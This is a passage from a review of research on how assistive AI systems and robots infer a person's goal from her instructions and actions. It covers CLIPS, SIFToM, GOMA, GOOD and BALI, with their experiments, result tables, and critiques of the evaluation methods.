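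An animal that turns because it hears a bell is still the most awkward case for inverse planning. The tornado is easy to handle because being thrown through the air is not an action, so it is no evidence about a goal. The animal that hears the bell does turn of its own accord, but for a reason unrelated to what it wants. A model that doesn't represent the bell will attribute the turn to the animal's goal. CLIPS explains every step as the result of the principal following a plan more or less carefully.

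### Judging a team's goal as it acts

Experiments in which people choose between two objects show that they combine the evidence from words and actions, but not how much weight they give to each. Ying and colleagues wanted finer data and wanted to see how judgements change over time. Their listener model extends one by Stacy and others (2021), which applied the "Imagined We" idea to communication.

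Researchers drew six maps of the Doors, Keys and Gems puzzle and made 20 animations in which a human and a robot cooperate to reach one of four gems. For each animation they wrote an instruction from the human to the robot, such as "Pass me the blue key." They recruited 120 American adults online and split them into two groups of 60. One group saw the instruction before anything moved, and the other saw the same animations without it. Each person judged 10 of the 20 animations. Each animation paused at four or five points, starting before the first move, and at every pause people ticked all the gems they thought likely. The researchers divided the probability equally among the ticked gems, so if someone ticked two, each got 0.5. They paid a bonus for accuracy and discarded one participant whose score was unusually low.

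In one animation, the human could walk straight to the green gem, but the other three gems and the robot were locked behind a red door and a blue door. The instruction was "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" Participants who saw it favoured the yellow and blue gems from the start, since those were closer to the blue door. Someone who wanted the green gem would not have needed help, and someone who wanted the red gem would have asked for the red door. Participants who did not see the instruction at first thought all four gems about equally likely, and still thought green possible after the robot had picked up the blue key. Their judgments became similar to the other group's only when the robot unlocked the blue door.

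Averaged over all the animations, the true gem received these probabilities:

| | First pause | Middle pause | Last pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the instruction | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Model with the instruction | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| People without the instruction | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model without the instruction | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

The words had most of their effect immediately. People who had read a one-sentence instruction and seen no movement were already more accurate (0.51) than people who had watched half of the animation without the instruction (0.44). The instruction usually narrowed the goal to one or two gems, and the moves between the first and middle pauses added little information. The later moves resolved the remaining uncertainty, and by the end the two groups were almost equally accurate. People also agreed with each other more when they had the instruction,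 with a standard deviation across participants of 0.150, compared with 0.188 without it.

Some of this timing comes from the design. The instruction always arrived before the first move, so the comparison at the first pause is between an instruction and no evidence, and 0.23 is about what guessing among four gems would give. The result shows how much a well-chosen instruction helps at the start, but not that words would still dominate if the principal spoke halfway through, when her path had already ruled out two of the gems.

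The model's probabilities correlated closely with people's, at 0.965 for the group with the instruction and 0.925 for the group without it. To find out how much the words contributed, Ying and colleagues also compared the group with the instruction to a version of the model that ignored it, and the correlation fell to 0.87. They had tuned one number, the temperature T, and chose T = 1 because it fit both groups well. The fit did not depend much on this choice. It began to fall above T = 1 for the group with the instruction and above T = 2 for the other, which suggests that people allow for a modest amount of carelessness in the players.

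### Judging how to help

An assistant has to work out how to help as well as what someone wants, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked their human judges about both. They recruited 100 American adults and gave each of them 15 of the 30 grid problems they had designed for CLIPS, so that 50 people judged each problem. This time the judges watched the principal act first and saw her instruction at the end. They then ticked the gems she might want and chose how the robot should help from a list of keys to collect and doors to unlock, so they didn't have to solve the whole puzzle.

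The researchers varied the problems after watching how people communicated in exploratory studies. Some instructions could refer to several keys or doors, and some mentioned only part of what the principal needed. Some announced her own next move and also asked the robot to make one. In some problems, her goal remained uncertain even after all the evidence. In one problem, the principal asked for "this" door when two doors were equally close to her, but both the judges and CLIPS could tell from the rest of the scene which one she meant.

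CLIPS had a correlation of 0.93 with people's average judgements about goals and 0.96 with their average choices of help. Versions that used only the instruction did worse, at 0.74 for goals and 0.83 for help, and versions that used only the actions did worse still, at 0.15 and 0.45. A program that took the instruction literally, without considering the principal's goal, had a correlation of only about 0.5 for help, which suggests that people did not take the instructions literally.

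On average, the judges gave the true gem a probability of 0.67, compared with 0.74 for CLIPS, although certainty was impossible in some of the problems. About 83% of the help they chose was correct. The judges did not always agree with one another. The median judge had a correlation of 0.85 with the group average for goals and 0.87 for help, and the middle half of the judges ranged from 0.71 to 0.94 for goals and from 0.65 to 0.95 for help.

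CLIPS matched the judges' average answers more closely than most individual judges did. This is partly to be expected, because someone who ticks gems can express only a few probabilities, such as 1, 0.5 or 0.33, while CLIPS and an average over 50 people can give almost any value. Averaging also cancels out individual mistakes. The single-judge figures are useful mainly as a sign that the average is a stable target, which is how Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use them.

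### What a high correlation leaves open

A correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. If people give four gems 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and a model gives them 47.5%, 32.5%, 17.5% and 2.5%, the correlation is exactly 1, even though the model is more confident than the people. Similarly, in Ying and colleagues' data, the model gave the true gem 0.64 at the first pause and people gave it 0.51. The difference matters because an assistant that is too sure of a goal will commit to it when a person would still be hedging.

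Easy cases also push the figure up. By the end of each of Ying and colleagues' animations, the team has almost reached a gem, and any sensible observer would give that gem a probability near 1 and the others near 0. This is why a model that ignored the instruction still reached 0.87. In the CLIPS problems, the action-only version fell to 0.15 because the principal had made few or no moves when she spoke. This gap has more to do with when the researchers stopped the action than with how people weigh words against behaviour.

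Averages can also hide how individuals reason. Suppose a group gives the blue and yellow gems 0.5 each on average. Everyone may have ticked both, or half the group may have been certain of blue and the other half certain of yellow. A model that predicts 0.5 matches the average in both cases, but describes the individuals only in the first. Franke and Degen (2016) examined this in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, using word games like Frank and Goodman's. A model in which people differ in how deeply they reason about the speaker predicted the data better than one in which everybody reasons alike, especially for listeners.

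Two very different models can also fit the same judgements. Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez (2021), in *Quantitative mental state attributions in language understanding*, showed this in a task that reversed the usual inference. Listeners inferred what a speaker could see from how she described things. The speaker looked at two displays of four shapes, but a blind spot in the same position in both hid one shape in each. She named one shape in each display, for instance "the square" and "the green triangle". If she said just "the triangle" when there were two, she probably couldn't see one of them, because otherwise she would have mentioned the colour. Participants marked which shapes she meant and where her blind spot was.

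The researchers' main model reasoned about the speaker's choice of words in this way, and allowed for speakers who use more adjectives than they need. A simpler, deductive model assumed only that she never names a shape she can't see. Both had a correlation of 0.99 with people's judgements about which shapes she meant, so those judgements, the only ones most experiments on reference ask for, gave no grounds for preferring either model. For judgements about the blind spot, the main model's correlation was 0.95 and the simpler one's was 0.56. Here too, individuals' judgements were noisier than the average, and the main model's correlation with single participants' judgements about the blind spot averaged 0.59. Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez reasonably defend averaging as a way to remove the noise of reporting a judgement on a trackpad, but it may also remove real differences between people.

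A stronger test of the joint model would use puzzles in which it disagrees with a simpler rule that also uses both words and actions, such as "fetch the requested key nearest to where the principal is heading." Neither grid study tested such a rule. Almost all of their baselines left out a source of evidence or the principal's goal. The exception was GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that also accepts images. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave it the rules, the instruction and the last frame of each animation, but its answers barely correlated with people's, so it was not a serious rival explanation. The studies therefore give good reason to think that people use both words and actions, but much weaker reason to think that people combine them by the model's formula.

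The materials also favoured the model. The researchers who designed it wrote the instructions, which mostly concerned keys and doors, the things the model treats as worth mentioning. Ying and colleagues produced the players' moves partly with an automated planner, then edited them by hand to make them more varied and ambiguous. A planning model can easily interpret a team that moves roughly as a planner would. Everyone knew that there were exactly four possible goals, and both players could see the whole map. Listeners in a kitchen have no list of possible goals and often can't tell what the speaker has noticed.

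Experiments with scripted speech may misrepresent how people understand conversation. Brown-Schmidt and Tanenhaus tracked people's eyes during unscripted conversation and found no sign of the usual competition effects, in which a listener briefly considers other objects that fit the words heard so far. The conversation had already narrowed down what the words could refer to. A single written sentence at the beginning or end of an animation doesn't give people this kind of conversational history.

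The judges in both grid studies were observers. This suited Ying and colleagues' study, because their model describes an outsider watching a team. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' judges came closer to the assistant's position, but they only ticked what the robot should do and never saw what followed. A partner who fetches the wrong key learns of the mistake immediately from the principal's next move or complaint, and can correct it. A partner can also ask for clarification, as the helpers in the cooking experiment could at any time, but a judge who was unsure which key the principal wanted could only tick more boxes.

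## Tests of simulated assistants that receive ambiguous commands

Besides showing their grid problems to human judges, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran them to completion with CLIPS as the assistant. CLIPS observed a simulated principal's moves and words and chose its own moves to help her finish the task. This let the researchers measure how much time an assistant saves by considering the principal's actions as well as her words.

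### Two test environments

The researchers wrote 30 problems for Doors, Keys and Gems and 25 for VirtualHome, a simulator of household chores. The puzzle has four possible goals, one for each gem, while the household scenes have more: six for food preparation (three salads and three stews) and twelve each for table setting and drinks. In the table-setting scene, the principal wants to lay between one and four places, with plates only, with plates and cutlery, or with plates, cutlery and bowls. CLIPS worked from a PDDL description of each scene, so it did not have to recognise objects in images. It estimated the cost of a plan with a formula that counts the remaining items and movements. This was faster and more stable than searching for plans, but the researchers had to derive the formula by hand for VirtualHome.

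### How context settles a command

In one puzzle with three red keys, the principal asks for "the red key". An assistant that considers only her words has to choose among the three at random or by distance. CLIPS inferred that she wanted the yellow gem, which required Key 2.

In the puzzle where the speaker asks for "this" door, two doors are equally close to her, so distance doesn't show which one she means. Given her moves, only the red gem is a likely goal, so CLIPS chose Door 3.

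In another puzzle, the principal asks for one red key but needs two to reach the red gem. CLIPS allows for requests that mention only part of a plan, so it inferred the goal and picked up both keys. The literal assistants picked up only one, as she had asked, which left her one key short.

An instruction can also describe both players' moves. In one problem, the principal says that she will get a red key and asks the assistant to unlock a blue door. Her statement about the key is also evidence of her plan, because she would not have mentioned a red key if she had no use for one. CLIPS unlocked Door 4, which let her unlock Door 5 herself.

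The right help can be clear even when the goal is still uncertain. In one puzzle, the principal asks for a yellow key while on her way to a red one. Three gems on the left of the map remain plausible goals, but all three require the yellow key on the left, so CLIPS fetched that one. Likewise, in the puzzle with two red doors, CLIPS opened the one that leads to both likely gems.

In the VirtualHome example, the principal puts three plates on the table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?" without saying how many. Her words fit eight of the twelve table-setting goals, since cutlery is part of two kinds of setting and each kind comes in four sizes. Her plates fit six, because a table with three plates must be for three or four people. Only four goals fit both. A principal laying four places would still need another plate and might well have asked for it, so three forks and three knives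 is the best guess. She may also want bowls, but the assistant can bring the cutlery without knowing that.

### What each source of evidence contributes

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared CLIPS with several baselines, including two ablations, which are versions of the system with one part removed. The words-only version keeps the planner and the language model but ignores the principal's moves, so the difference in performance between it and CLIPS measures how much observing those moves helps. Comparing CLIPS with the actions-only version, which ignores the instruction, does the same for the instruction.

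The literal listeners instead ignore the principal's goal. They use a language model to infer which command she gave, then plan how to carry it out. In the puzzle, one version satisfies the command in the most efficient way, and the other picks at random among the objects that match. The last baseline is GPT-4V.

In the table, precision is the share of the assistant's help that was correct, such as the right keys or the right cutlery. Plan length is relative to CLIPS, so 1.26 means the plan was 26% longer.

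| | Puzzle: probability of true goal | Puzzle: precision | Puzzle: plan length | VirtualHome: probability of true goal | VirtualHome: precision | VirtualHome: plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 1.30 |
| Literal, cheapest match | – | 0.65 | 1.55 | – | 0.64 | 1.48 |
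| Literal, random match | – | 0.58 | 1.54 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | – | – | – | – |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | – | – | – | – |

The VirtualHome tests used only one literal listener because their instructions were unclear about the number or type of item, rather than about which particular object the principal meant.

Most of the improvement in the puzzle came from reasoning about why the principal would make a request. The literal listener and the words-only version read the same sentences, but the words-only version also reasoned about her goal, and precision rose from 0.65 to 0.90. Adding her moves raised precision to 0.97, though with only 30 puzzles this smaller gain could be partly chance. Her moves improved recall (the share of the needed help that the assistant covered) more clearly, from 0.83 to 0.97.

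Watching the principal's actions helped more in VirtualHome than in the puzzle. The words-only assistant had a recall of 0.96 in VirtualHome but a precision of only 0.59, so it supplied nearly everything the principal needed along with a good deal that she didn't, as one would expect of an assistant that hears "the forks and knives" and ignores the three plates. The actions-only version gave the true goal a probability of 0.25, which is better than guessing among six or twelve goals. In the puzzle it gave the true goal a probability of 0.31, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four gems.

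The comparison with the literal listeners is harder to interpret than the one between the ablations. The researchers made the listeners' task easier by cutting the instructions about both players down to the part meant for the assistant. But a literal listener gave no further help once it had carried out the command. After that, only the principal could move in the puzzle, and only she could pick things up in VirtualHome. The extra 55% in plan length therefore comes partly from the assistant stopping work and partly from its misreading the request.

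GPT-4V's figure of 0.29 came from a November 2023 preview model that was given no worked examples. It invented labels for objects and misjudged which gems were behind which doors. When the principal asked for "the red key", it concluded that she wanted the red gem. Its explanations did follow the rule that keys open doors of the same colour, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suspected that a language model would do better with a symbolic description of the map. After the paper first appeared, they corrected GPT-4V's scores for help, and 0.39 is the corrected figure. Later models have changed the comparison considerably.

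### A fixed belief and a simulated partner

In the main test, CLIPS computed its probabilities when the principal spoke and kept them fixed while it helped. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did this to match what the human judges had seen. But a real assistant would keep watching, and in a second test, where the assistants kept updating their probabilities, the advantage of CLIPS looked much smaller.

| Plan length, relative to CLIPS with fixed beliefs | Puzzle, fixed | Puzzle, updating | VirtualHome, fixed | VirtualHome, updating |
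|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Words only | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 1.68 | 1.15 | 1.30 | 1.03 |

The actions-only assistant gained the most. In the puzzle its precision rose from 0.43 to 0.88, because it could infer from the principal's later moves what it would have learned from her instruction at the start. In VirtualHome it finished sooner on average than CLIPS, but that result depends on one problem in which CLIPS and the simulated principal got stuck reacting to each other. The words-only assistant didn't improve, since the principal said nothing more. An instruction was therefore useful largely because it came early, and it matters most where a wrong first move is hard to undo, as when a key works only once.

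The principal in these tests was a program that followed a prepared plan for as long as it could, and switched to a new joint plan if the assistant's moves made the old one impossible. It also compared two explanations of the assistant's behaviour, that the assistant was helping it towards its goal and that the assistant was moving at random. Once random movement was ten times more likely, the principal finished the task alone. The design is sensible, but it favours CLIPS, which assumes a principal who has a joint plan and expects the assistant to do its part. The tests do not show what happens with a person who changes her mind, or who stops to watch what the robot is doing.

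The principal never corrected the assistant in words. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allowed only one instruction per puzzle, because a second would have made the goal too easy to infer, but ten of the VirtualHome problems have more than one. In the drinks scene, for example, the principal might say "Could you find two glasses?" and later "Get some forks as well." The first request leaves four possible goals for two people: wine, wine with cheese, juice, and juice with cupcakes. Only the two with food need forks, so the second request rules out the others. Which glasses to bring still depends on whether she has put out wine or juice, and CLIPS cannot ask her.

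### When the assistant mishears

CLIPS received every instruction as correct text, but a robot in a kitchen has to recognise speech first. *Pragmatic Embodied Spoken Instruction Following in Human-Robot Collaboration with Theory of Mind* (2024) tested whether the principal's actions can make up for speech recognition errors. The system is called SIFToM (theory of mind is the ability to attribute goals and beliefs to others). In its original form, the speech recogniser Whisper transcribed the speech, and the language model Llama 3.1 assessed which commands the transcript could plausibly represent. SIFToM combined this assessment with a prior over commands, inferred from the principal's earlier actions.

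In a robot demonstration, the principal put a bowl and milk on the table and then asked for the cereal. The room was noisy, and the transcript read "Can you pass the CD box?", though no CD was in sight. From the bowl and the milk, SIFToM inferred that she was probably making cereal and possibly coffee, and Llama rated "CD box" closer in sound to "cereal box" than to coffee. The robot fetched the cereal. Other systems, which also used a language model, tried to get a CD even though their prompt listed the objects she could want.

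The simulated test used 66 VirtualHome scenarios and 3,080 recordings, including accented speech, mispronounced words and background noise. SIFToM inferred the right task 74% of the time, compared with 70% for the best baseline and 80% for human listeners. SIFToM's errors were also less harmful than the other systems'. When people guessed wrong, they always chose something that was part of the principal's goal, and usually only the number of items was off. Of SIFToM's wrong guesses, 69.7% were part of the goal, compared with fewer than 40% for every other system. The principal would have finished sooner alone in about 4% of the trials with human guesses, 10% with SIFToM, and more than 18% with each of the other systems.

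A better transcript didn't reliably lead to better help. Google's Gemini made the fewest transcription errors, yet it inferred the goal about as well as a baseline that used only the words transcribed by Whisper. Across the systems, the correlation between transcription errors and accuracy was −0.12, though there were too few systems to rule out a real relationship.

The second test used 36 videos of a person preparing one of six breakfasts and asking Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, for help. SIFToM was right in 83% of them. A baseline that used only the video reached 64%, and one that combined the video with a transcript reached 58%. Adding the transcript lowered accuracy because the baseline could not discount words that made no sense in the scene. The four human raters got every video right, so SIFToM still fell well short of people, even though it had a complete list of possible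 goals.

A revised version of the paper builds SIFToM on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model that accepts images. According to the abstract, adding the explicit inference raised Flash's performance above that of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and close to human accuracy in the difficult cases.

### When the assistant should speak

In the CLIPS tests, both players knew where everything was. If each knows something that the other doesn't, a helpful assistant may need to say something. Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *GOMA*, proposed a rule for deciding when. GOMA, or goal-oriented mental alignment, infers the principal's goal from her actions and messages by Bayes' rule, and also estimates what she believes about the location of each object. It then compares the plan she would follow now with the plan she would follow if she knew one more fact:

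R(share a fact) = KL(her plan with the fact ‖ her plan without it) − C

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. C is the penalty for speaking, and silence scores zero. Suppose the principal is opening the fridge to look for plates that are on the coffee table. In this invented example, the chance that she goes to the coffee table next is 0.1 now and would be 0.9 if she knew the plates were there. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. If the penalty is 1, telling her scores 0.76, so the assistant speaks. If she isn't looking for plates, knowing where they are wouldn't change her plan, so telling her scores −1 and the assistant stays quiet. GOMA applies the same calculation to its own plan to decide whether to ask her for information.

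GOMA's rule scores a fact by how much it would change the person's plan, which is only a proxy for how much time it would save her. A fact that sends her down a different but equally long route also gets a high score. GOMA can also communicate only about the state of objects and tasks. It can ask where a fork is or how far she has got with the cooking, but not which goal she has in mind.

Ying, Jha and colleagues tested GOMA in a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which the two players work in separate rooms. Hot food cools while it waits, so they have to finish at about the same time. An assistant that reported every finished step and regularly asked about the principal's progress had a total penalty of 72.0 for moves, messages and cold food. The penalty was 65.05 for an assistant that never spoke and 58.06 for GOMA. In 25 VirtualHome scenarios with a simulated principal, GOMA's team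 was 55.8% faster than the principal alone. The VirtualHome tests also included CoELA, an assistant built on a large language model. When the principal asked CoELA to find a fork, it later announced that it had found one, but didn't mention other items she was looking for, even though it had seen them.

The researchers then replaced the simulated principal with 12 people from three universities, who each worked with every version of the assistant over a chat window. GOMA again gave the largest speedup. With the simulated principal, whose attention was not limited, an assistant that shared random facts about objects had been slightly better than a silent one. This advantage disappeared with people, because they stopped reading its messages. People also thought that only GOMA understood their goal, although CoELA inferred goals by the same method. They could judge an assistant's understanding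 only from what it told them. Each participant did one task with each assistant, so the study is too small to estimate the size of these differences precisely.

### Other household tests

Like CLIPS, Wan, Wu and colleagues' *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* starts from the idea that people leave things out of their instructions because they assume the listener already knows much about their goals. In its framework, FISER, a model first infers the person's intention and then plans. On HandMeThat, a benchmark of ambiguous household requests, this worked better than going straight from the request to actions, and better than prompting large language models to reason step by step. FISER uses trained neural networks for the inference, so its success supports inferring the goal first, but not the particular calculation in CLIPS.

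The timing of help matters as well as its content. *Situated Instruction Following Under Ambiguous Human Intent* criticises earlier tests for placing the assistant alone in an empty house, where instructions are artificially complete. Its own tasks include a person who moves around. If she asks for a mug while heading to one of several rooms, a human helper would wait a moment to see which one she enters. This kind of ambiguity often confused the models tested. CLIPS would not wait to see which room she enters, because its decision rule gives no value to finding out more.

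*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) goes further in limiting what each agent knows. It is a benchmark of 300 tasks in a simulated household, where agents have private information and can exchange only limited messages. An agent has to act on what the others do and don't know, whereas most earlier tests of theory of mind ask a direct question, such as where someone believes a cup to be.

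## Inferring goals that are not on a fixed list

CLIPS and SIFToM both choose from a complete list of possible goals, such as four gems, twelve ways to lay a table or six breakfasts. Nobody can write such a list for a real kitchen, where the same ingredients can become countless dishes. Building tasks can also have too many possible goals to list. One puzzle uses nine coloured pieces on a four-by-four-by-four grid, so each side view of the finished structure is a four-by-four picture. Each square can be empty or show one of nine colours, which allows ten quadrillion pictures, although the shapes of the pieces rule out most of them.

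A long list of goals takes a lot of computation, because inverse planning has to simulate a planner for each one. An incomplete list is worse, because Bayes' rule divides by the total over the listed goals, so their probabilities add up to one even when the true goal isn't among them. Suppose an assistant considers only pasta and salad, which it thinks equally likely, and the principal, who is making soup, boils some water. If someone making pasta would do that with probability 0.6 and someone making salad with probability 0.02, the assistant gives pasta a probability of 97%.

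When the possible goals are not listed in advance, an assistant usually keeps a short list and revises it. It proposes a few goals, scores each against the speaker's words and actions, and replaces the poor ones with new proposals. The result depends on how good the proposals are and how they are scored.

### Proposing goals from actions alone

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) applies this remedy to a game called Block Words, in which an observer watches someone stack lettered blocks and guesses the word being spelled. The 9 to 11 blocks in each round could spell between 145 and 807 English words.

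Their method is a particle filter, which keeps a small set of weighted guesses (the particles) and revises it after every action. A simple model of which letters tend to follow one another generates the guesses, and inverse planning scores them. If the player has stacked "i" on "nk", the model might propose "pink". If the player next puts "t" on top of the "p" block, "pink" becomes improbable, because someone spelling it would not have covered a letter she needed.

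Each new guess starts with this weight:

weight = P(goal, plans, actions so far) / Q(goal)

The numerator measures how well the goal explains everything observed, including how common the word is. Q is the probability that the letter model would propose that word. Dividing by Q corrects for the model proposing some words more often than others. If it proposes "pink" four times as often as "sink", each "pink" guess gets a quarter of the weight, other things being equal. After each action, the filter multiplies the weights by the likelihood of that action, then draws a new set of guesses in proportion to the weights, so low-weight guesses tend to disappear.

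Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the filter with the guesses of 100 Americans, who typed as many words as they liked and could delete them later. The researchers discarded 175 of 800 responses because the participants who gave them had never changed their guesses or had only added to them. They measured similarity by the overlap between two distributions, since a correlation would have been inflated by the hundreds of words that neither the model nor the people considered. The overlap with people was 0.35 for a filter with only two guesses, 0.31 for an exact calculation over every possible word, and 0.30 to 0.32 for the letter model without inverse planning. All of these were well below the overlap of 0.44 between two halves of the human group.

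The filter was also much faster. With two guesses, it took 0.08 seconds per action, compared with 7.31 seconds for the exact calculation, and assigned slightly more probability to the true word (0.18 compared with 0.15). With so few guesses, its results varied a lot from run to run, but even 50 guesses took under a second.

A filter can't score a goal that hasn't been proposed. In one round the word was "chump", and the first moves suggested "jump" or "hump". Most people didn't think of "chump" until the last step, and the filter with two guesses didn't propose it until then either. The exact calculation gave it a substantial probability earlier. The set of possible goals was also less open than the paper's title suggests, because the researchers had a dictionary that contained every answer. The player never speaks, so the method doesn't use speech as evidence.

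### Proposing goals from dialogue alone

GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue), by contrast, infers goals from conversation and ignores the principal's actions. In *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2024) replaced the dictionary with a language model, which writes candidate goals as ordinary sentences. In the original version, the language model also supplies the likelihood. For each candidate goal, GOOD prompts the model to role-play a person with that goal, such as wanting noodles, and adds up the log-probabilities the model assigns to each piece of what the principal said. GOOD then applies Bayes' rule. Like CLIPS, GOOD works from goal to words, but it has no plan or command in between.

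GOOD can also detect that its list of goals is inadequate. It includes a candidate called the "Unspecified Goal", for which the language model role-plays a person with no stated goal. Suppose the other candidates are cocoa and noodles and the principal says "I'd like something refreshing". A person with no stated goal is more likely to say this than someone who wants cocoa or noodles, so the unspecified goal ranks highest and GOOD proposes new goals. It removes a goal that has been the least likely for several rounds or that the language model judges irrelevant.

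The evidence that this helps is mixed. Ma and colleagues tested a grocery shopper and a simulated household robot, with a language model also playing the users. Human raters preferred the results of GOOD to those of a version that asked a language model which goal was most likely. But Ma and colleagues found no significant difference between GOOD and a version that kept no goals and acted on the whole conversation.

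*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) presents a revised GOOD that treats the problem as an assistance game in which the hidden goal is a set that can grow and shrink. A principal who starts with "buy cake ingredients" may add "vanilla cake for 12" and then "no dairy". The revision also drops the role-play. The language model now reads the dialogue and judges which of two candidate sets of goals is more likely, and GOOD ranks the candidates by their wins and losses. A set with 6 points for wins and 2 for losses scores 6/8, or 0.75. Several candidates can score above one half at once, so this score isn't the probability that the set is right. The model also judges the goals given the words, so GOOD doesn't calculate how probable the words would be under each goal.

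The revised paper tests scoring goals separately from proposing them, using 30 multiple-choice questions whose answers serve as the goals. When the candidates included the correct answer, in any of four rephrasings, pairwise ranking picked it every time, while asking the model directly succeeded in 56% to 63% of cases. When GOOD had to generate ten candidates itself, its accuracy fell to 33%, no better than the other methods. Since the ranking was perfect when the right answer was present, most of the generated lists probably lacked it. Answering exam questions is only a rough stand-in for guessing what a cook wants, but the results suggest that proposing goals is harder than scoring them.

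*Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* draws the same distinction for wearable assistants. People chose the right goal from a set of options 93% of the time, and the best model did so about 84% of the time. The benchmark separately tests whether a model can write down the goal without being given options.

### BALI: words and actions without a list

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, combined the two kinds of evidence in a system called BALI (Bidirectional Action–Language Inference). As far as they know, it is the first to do so without a fixed set of goals. A person and a robot cook together, taking turns. The person starts with an action and a loose preference, such as "I want something sweet and healthy". On each turn BALI goes through these steps:

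1. A language model condenses the preferences and actions so far into one sentence, which covers the likely dish, the stage of cooking, the items in use and the sensible next steps. This keeps the robot from overreacting to one ambiguous action.
2. A language model proposes plausible dishes and scores each for how well it fits the person's preferences and actions. Dishes that no longer fit drop out and new ones come in.
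3. If the robot is uncertain enough, it asks a question.
4. The robot builds a tree of possible next actions, alternating its own with the person's. A language model prunes the tree to actions that make sense for the current goals.
5. The robot scores each sequence of actions, carries out the first action of the best one, and starts again after the person's next move.

The scores in step 5 come from what Ghose and colleagues call attractor fields, which are lists of numbers for how strongly a goal or preference pulls towards each action. Fruit oatmeal pulls towards fetching oats and cutting fruit, and "healthy" pulls towards fruit and away from chocolate chips. A small language model trained as a judge supplies the numbers. An action's score is a weighted sum of the pulls from all the plausible goals and stated preferences, so an action that suits several dishes scores well even if the robot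 doesn't know which dish the person is making.

### When to ask, and what

Unlike CLIPS, BALI can ask questions, and it decides when to do so by comparing its uncertainty with the cost of interrupting. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one goal is certain and highest when all are equally probable:

ask if −Σ p(g) log p(g) > C(t) × log n

Here n is the number of plausible goals, and C(t) is the cost of interrupting. The cost jumps to a maximum when the robot asks a question, then falls linearly to a minimum. As an invented example, suppose four dishes have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the cost falls from 1.5 to 0.5 over ten steps. The entropy is 1.28 and log 4 is 1.39, a ratio of 0.92, so the robot may ask once the cost drops below 0.92, on the sixth step after its last question.

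Ghose and colleagues multiply the cost by log n because they consider it more valuable to resolve uncertainty when there are more goals, but the formula does not have that effect. With n equally probable goals the entropy is exactly log n, so the two cancel, and the robot is just as ready to ask about two dishes as about twenty. The rule also does not depend on whether the answer would change what the robot does. In the CLIPS puzzle where three possible gems all required the same yellow key, BALI's rule would favour a question whose answer made no difference to the next move.

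BALI chooses a question by considering several candidates and the answers the person might give to each. For each possible answer, it computes how probable each goal would then be, and it picks the question expected to reduce the entropy over goals the most. "Should the dish be warm or chilled?" is a good question if oatmeal and a parfait are equally likely. If someone making oatmeal would say "warm" nine times in ten and someone making a parfait would say it one time in ten, the expected entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats.

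This is the only place where BALI uses Bayes' rule. Even here, a language model supplies the probability of an answer given a goal, through the attractor fields. Everywhere else, the language model's score replaces the rule. When the person fetches oats or says "something sweet", the model rates how well each dish fits everything so far, and BALI doesn't multiply a prior by the probability of that action or sentence under each goal. Once the person answers a question, BALI adds the answer to the summary and the preferences, and the model rates the dishes again.

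As a result, BALI does not explicitly model how careful the person is, or the easier route she would have taken if she had wanted something else. The language model's ratings may reflect these factors, but nothing requires them to.

For simplicity, BALI also treats all answers to a question as equally probable, which can lead it to ask a less informative question. Suppose a smoothie has a probability of 4% and four other dishes have 24% each. "Will you use the blender?" singles out the smoothie, while "Will you use the pan?" separates two of the likely dishes from the other two. If "yes" and "no" count equally, the blender question appears to reduce entropy by 0.81 nats and the pan question by 0.70. But the person has only a 4% chance of saying "yes" to the blender. Weighting the answers by their probabilities gives reductions of 0.17 and 0.69, so the robot should ask about the pan.

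### BALI's tests

Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated cooking sessions. In each, a simulated person made one of 30 dishes, which took 22.7 steps on average, and stated two preferences that fitted the dish, such as "sweet" and "breakfast". A mistake was a step the recipe didn't need, and only the robot made mistakes.

The baselines included a language model that chose each action directly from the preferences, a version that used only actions, and GOOD. Top-1 accuracy is the share of steps at which the robot's first guess was the right dish, and top-3 accuracy is the share at which the right dish was among its first three guesses.

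| | Mistakes per session | Top-1 accuracy | Top-3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model only, small | 13.09 | 56.4% | 87.3% |
| Language model only, larger | 11.40 | 45.4% | 74.9% |
| Actions only | 11.75 | 49.8% | 87.3% |
| GOOD | 13.44 | 56.7% | 89.8% |
| BALI without questions | 4.90 | 57.5% | 98.1% |
| BALI with questions, small model | 4.10 | 75.2% | 98.8% |
| BALI with questions, larger model | 3.12 | 78.9% | 98.9% |

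BALI without questions made about a third as many mistakes as GOOD, but its first guess was hardly ever better, so better identification of the most likely dish can't explain the difference. A more plausible explanation is that BALI chooses actions that suit several dishes at once, and the right dish was almost always among its top three. The researchers' adaptation of GOOD acted on its most probable goal without looking ahead. When BALI could ask questions, it asked an average of 1.94 per session. Part of the improvement from 4.90 to 3.12 mistakes comes from the larger model, since the small one with questions still made 4.10.

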